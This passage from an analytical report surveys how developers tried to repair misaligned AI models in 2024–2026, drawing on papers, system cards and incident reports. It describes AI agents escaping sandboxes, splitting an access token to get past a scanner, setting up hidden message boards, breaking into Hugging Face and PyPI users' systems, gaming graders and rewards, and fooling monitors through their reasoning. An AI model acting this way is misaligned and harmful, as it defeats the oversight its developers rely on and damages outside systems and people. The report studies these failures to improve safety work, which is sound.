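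*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that did not use that knowledge. Its adversary made the right answer less likely without aiming for any particular wrong one. This usually protected models against new attacks and planted triggers better than ordinary adversarial training did. For removing triggers from a text-writing model, however, it did better with one dataset and worse with another, though the triggers were the same. Some settings left the planted behaviour more firmly in place than before.

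The method may also suppress an ability without deleting it. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. On average, retraining recovered about 75% of the lost performance when they had used standard forgetting methods and 60% when they had added latent attacks to those methods. The adversary also searches only for changes its designers allow, so a model can resist all of them and still fail in use.

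### Keeping some measurements out of training

Internal measurements can show whether a repair worked, but using them in training can make them unreliable, as happened with the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment. For example, Santos-Grueiro's second paper describes training models to remove internal signals that a small classifier could use to tell one context from another, in the hope that their behaviour would stop depending on the context. One test was whether a model would agree that the Earth is flat when talking to someone who believed it.

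As the training pressure increased, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance while the model still agreed with the false claim. The agreement stopped only at about twice that pressure. In other tests, the bad behaviour disappeared while the classifier could still identify the context, or disappeared and came back as the pressure increased. The tests used a few fixed prompts, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the results show that the classifier's failure was not proof of a repair.

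Developers can avoid this by using some measurements only for checking, not for training. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training, so they cannot reward the reasoning for looking innocent. Training on answers can still change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. Khursheed and colleagues' results are a reason to keep checking how much a monitor catches, even when no grader has read the reasoning.

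Even if developers never train on a test, they can still select for models that pass it, as the first section explained. Suppose an audit catches 95% of models that hide a failure, and developers try 20 different repairs, all of which hide the failure. If the audit results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the repaired models passes. Developers who release the first model that passes would then probably release one with a hidden failure.

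Auditors who work separately from the repair team can reduce this risk by limiting how often developers may try again, reporting every failed attempt, and changing their tests between attempts. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, which made it harder to adjust the method until it gave a reassuring answer. They also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outside auditors could use. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. Independent auditors will therefore have less accurate forecasts unless developers give them access to recent conversations.

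## What developers' repair records show

Developers repeatedly stress-test and repair the models they release, and they publish part of the record. System cards, published with new models, report safety test results. Incident reports describe failures that the tests missed, and announcements of pauses explain what a developer changed before it resumed training. These documents cover the most capable models and include real break-ins, which few experiments do. But the model, the tests and the safeguards usually all change from one document to the next, so a lower failure rate could come from any of them. For example, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and introduces a new set of alignment tests. Those tests can show a trend only if OpenAI also runs them on older models.

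The documents also mix two kinds of response. Developers can change what training rewards or which situations it covers, which may change the learned objective. They can also contain the model by limiting what it can reach, and monitor it by watching what it does and stopping it if necessary. Containment can prevent harm even if the model's tendencies stay the same, so an absence of incidents afterwards is weak evidence about its objective. The two kinds of response overlap when containment applies during training. A model with no internet access in training cannot earn reward by looking up answers online, so training does not strengthen that habit, but the model also gets no practice at leaving an available connection unused.

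### OpenAI's repairs in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what a program can do, it often looked for a way out, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case, OpenAI told it to post results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

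OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It found that the model lost track of instructions during long tasks, and that training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Forgetting cannot explain the split token, however, because the model was deliberately evading a control. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. The replay mainly tested the safeguards on known failures, so it provides little evidence of what the retrained model would do without them.

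OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already started leaving each other messages in May on an internal server for installing software. They also learned to reach the internet through the server.

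Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the company failed to act on this and other warning signs. When the server failed in early July, the staff who responded did not know about the message board. They closed one route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Within days they were running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Rebuilding the server was a symptom repair, like deleting the file that gave agents full marks on SWE-bench.

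Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and grading code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. The test also encouraged cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer but continued for days because they believed that the grader also checked how they had found it, which the version OpenAI used did not. They seem to have been pursuing whatever they thought would satisfy the grader, which is unusually direct evidence about a learned objective.

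OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation, better reward models, more training in honesty, and broader monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. To address the causes of the break-in, OpenAI was also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. It was building environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Unlike the server repair, these changes could alter what models learn to pursue.

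OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the best evidence of improvement. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra is a new model with different pretraining and grading, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one repair. OpenAI also built the test from a known incident, so it does not show how Astra would respond to a different temptation. Astra may also have recognised the honeypots, which the anti-scheming study could not rule out for its own tests. OpenAI does not report how many tests it ran, and even zero attempts in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

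The setting can matter as much as the model. In another test based on the incident, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, without any retraining.

In September, after these changes, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. On 22 October, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further vulnerabilities, including one that could have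 let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI also cancelled the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Withholding a model protects users but doesn't repair it. The model failed the honesty tests even though OpenAI had announced more honesty training in August. It may have been less honest than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have made its tests or standards stricter.

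| Failure | Reported change to training | Reported containment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model leaves its sandbox | training to remember instructions | monitor for whole sequences of actions, more control for users |
| Agents misuse the internal server, early July | none | one route closed, credentials removed, server rebuilt |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | better reward models and graders, new environments | stronger isolation, broader monitoring |
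| Research model reaches the internet, September | none | internet access barred in training, flaws fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests | none | none, release cancelled |

### Cheating in Claude's training since 2025

Anthropic's documents cover one failure, cheating on training tasks, over a longer period. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) begins with Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic did not notice that model's tendency to exploit its rewards until late in training. It then built classifiers to detect such behaviour and expanded them with each generation of models.

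In February 2026, Mythos Preview developed a new form of cheating while Anthropic was training it. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that did not mention one, and earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments before continuing. Restarting from an earlier version also worked better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

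By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because they had problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed. Some faulty environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

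Later models still showed a milder form of this cheating. Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 security incidents counts training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, found an argument for ignoring it and then broke it. For Mythos 5, these made up 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In 42% of these episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check the constraint. For the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate stayed at around 2.5% throughout training.

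These figures do not form a trend, because the 10% counts environments, the later figures count episodes, and the mix of environments changed from model to model. A steady rate could mean that the newer models were just as prone to cheat, or that they were less prone to it but had more opportunities.

An experiment by Anthropic provides clearer evidence that faulty environments matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The training therefore affected behavior well beyond the original tasks, which suggests that repairing environments can prevent serious failures elsewhere. However, a model trained on only a few faulty environments might behave quite differently.

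### The July disclosures and Anthropic's response

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its outputs kept describing everything as simulated. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's outputs became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

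Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but it recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission. In reruns from the original situation, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. Similar break-ins may therefore need different repairs. Teaching Opus 4.7 to check for permission would address its mistake, but Mythos 5 also needs to stop explaining away inconvenient evidence.

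In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it did pause its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the disclosures. It used that time to build a classifier to flag escape attempts, and adjusted it so that training would not encourage models to evade it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review and others pending an updated classifier. The immediate response was thus mainly containment and monitoring, and most of the reported changes to rewards and environments dated from February and April.

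A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic applied one of its monitors to the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

### Eight models on the same tests

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated scenarios and ran them on eight models. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the hidden answer lay outside the systems the model had permission to attack. Severely harmful actions included planting malicious software and breaking into someone else's system. In the sandbox scenario, the model could not complete an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking a boundary. These tests did not exist when Anthropic released the older models, so their original system cards have no comparable figures.

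| Model, roughly in order of release | Severely harmful action, capture the flag | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sandbox escapes fell substantially, apart from a sharp rise with Mythos 5. On the capture-the-flag scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6, so comparing them only with Mythos 5 would exaggerate the long-term improvement. The exact rates are uncertain because the automated tester that runs the scenarios adapts to each model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. When the newest models acted harmfully, they had always first stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

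A third test gives more reason for optimism. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios, with models going back to Claude 4. The older Sonnet and Opus models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than 2. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained these models, so it could not have tuned them to the test. It also found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on the same test, which may explain part of the improvement. However, Anthropic now uses the capture-the-flag and sandbox scenarios in its standard pre-release testing, so they will be weaker evidence about future models.

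### Narrow repairs or new ground

The failures may be continuing because the repairs are too narrow. OpenAI's server repair removed the agents' first route to the internet, but they soon found another. A research model gained internet access again in September, after the August improvements. Even good safeguards often covered too little. Before the break-in, OpenAI was monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which it happened. Anthropic had similarly paid too little attention to tests run in outside partners' environments.

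The other explanation is that old failures stay fixed while more capable models encounter new situations. A model that stops after a minute will never discover a flaw that takes an hour to find. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to check that they no longer work, and GPT-Red's declining success against successive models also fits this explanation. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work. If a repair halves that chance but tasks grow from one hour to 30, the chance of a violation in one task rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

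Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the same failure. Each of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 involved a different technical weakness, so classifying them by weakness would make each one a new failure. But the long-horizon model, the July agents and the September model all gained access that their developers had tried to prevent. That shared behaviour matters more than the particular weakness when the question is about learned objectives. Greater capability can explain why more attempts succeed, but it explains less fully why a model makes them.

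Some of Anthropic's results fit neither explanation. In its replay of the Mythos 5 incident, most older models declined to take the next harmful step more than half the time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. In another incident, Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time and the newer Opus 5 almost never did. A new model can apparently do worse than its predecessors in a situation they handled fairly well. Successive models may come from different training runs, so a repair to one does not automatically carry over to the next.

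Several figures could help settle the question:

- **Attempts per hour of work.** Developers could report how often models try to break a rule, with tasks of a fixed length and the safeguards switched off or only observing. A falling rate of attempts alongside more incidents would favour the new-ground explanation.
- **New tests on old models.** If older models fail a test built from a new incident when given the same time and tools, earlier repairs missed an existing weakness.
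- **Old tests on new models.** OpenAI could publish GPT-6.1 Astra's result on the honeypot test. If it made no attempts, like GPT-6 Astra, that repair lasted, at least on that test. If it made many, an old failure returned.
- **Retraining and containment separately.** Developers could test the same model before and after retraining, with and without the new safeguards, to show which change prevented the failures.

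Outside evaluators could supply some of these figures. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts, including some from before and after the incidents. METR could use them to count failed attempts as well as the break-ins that became public.
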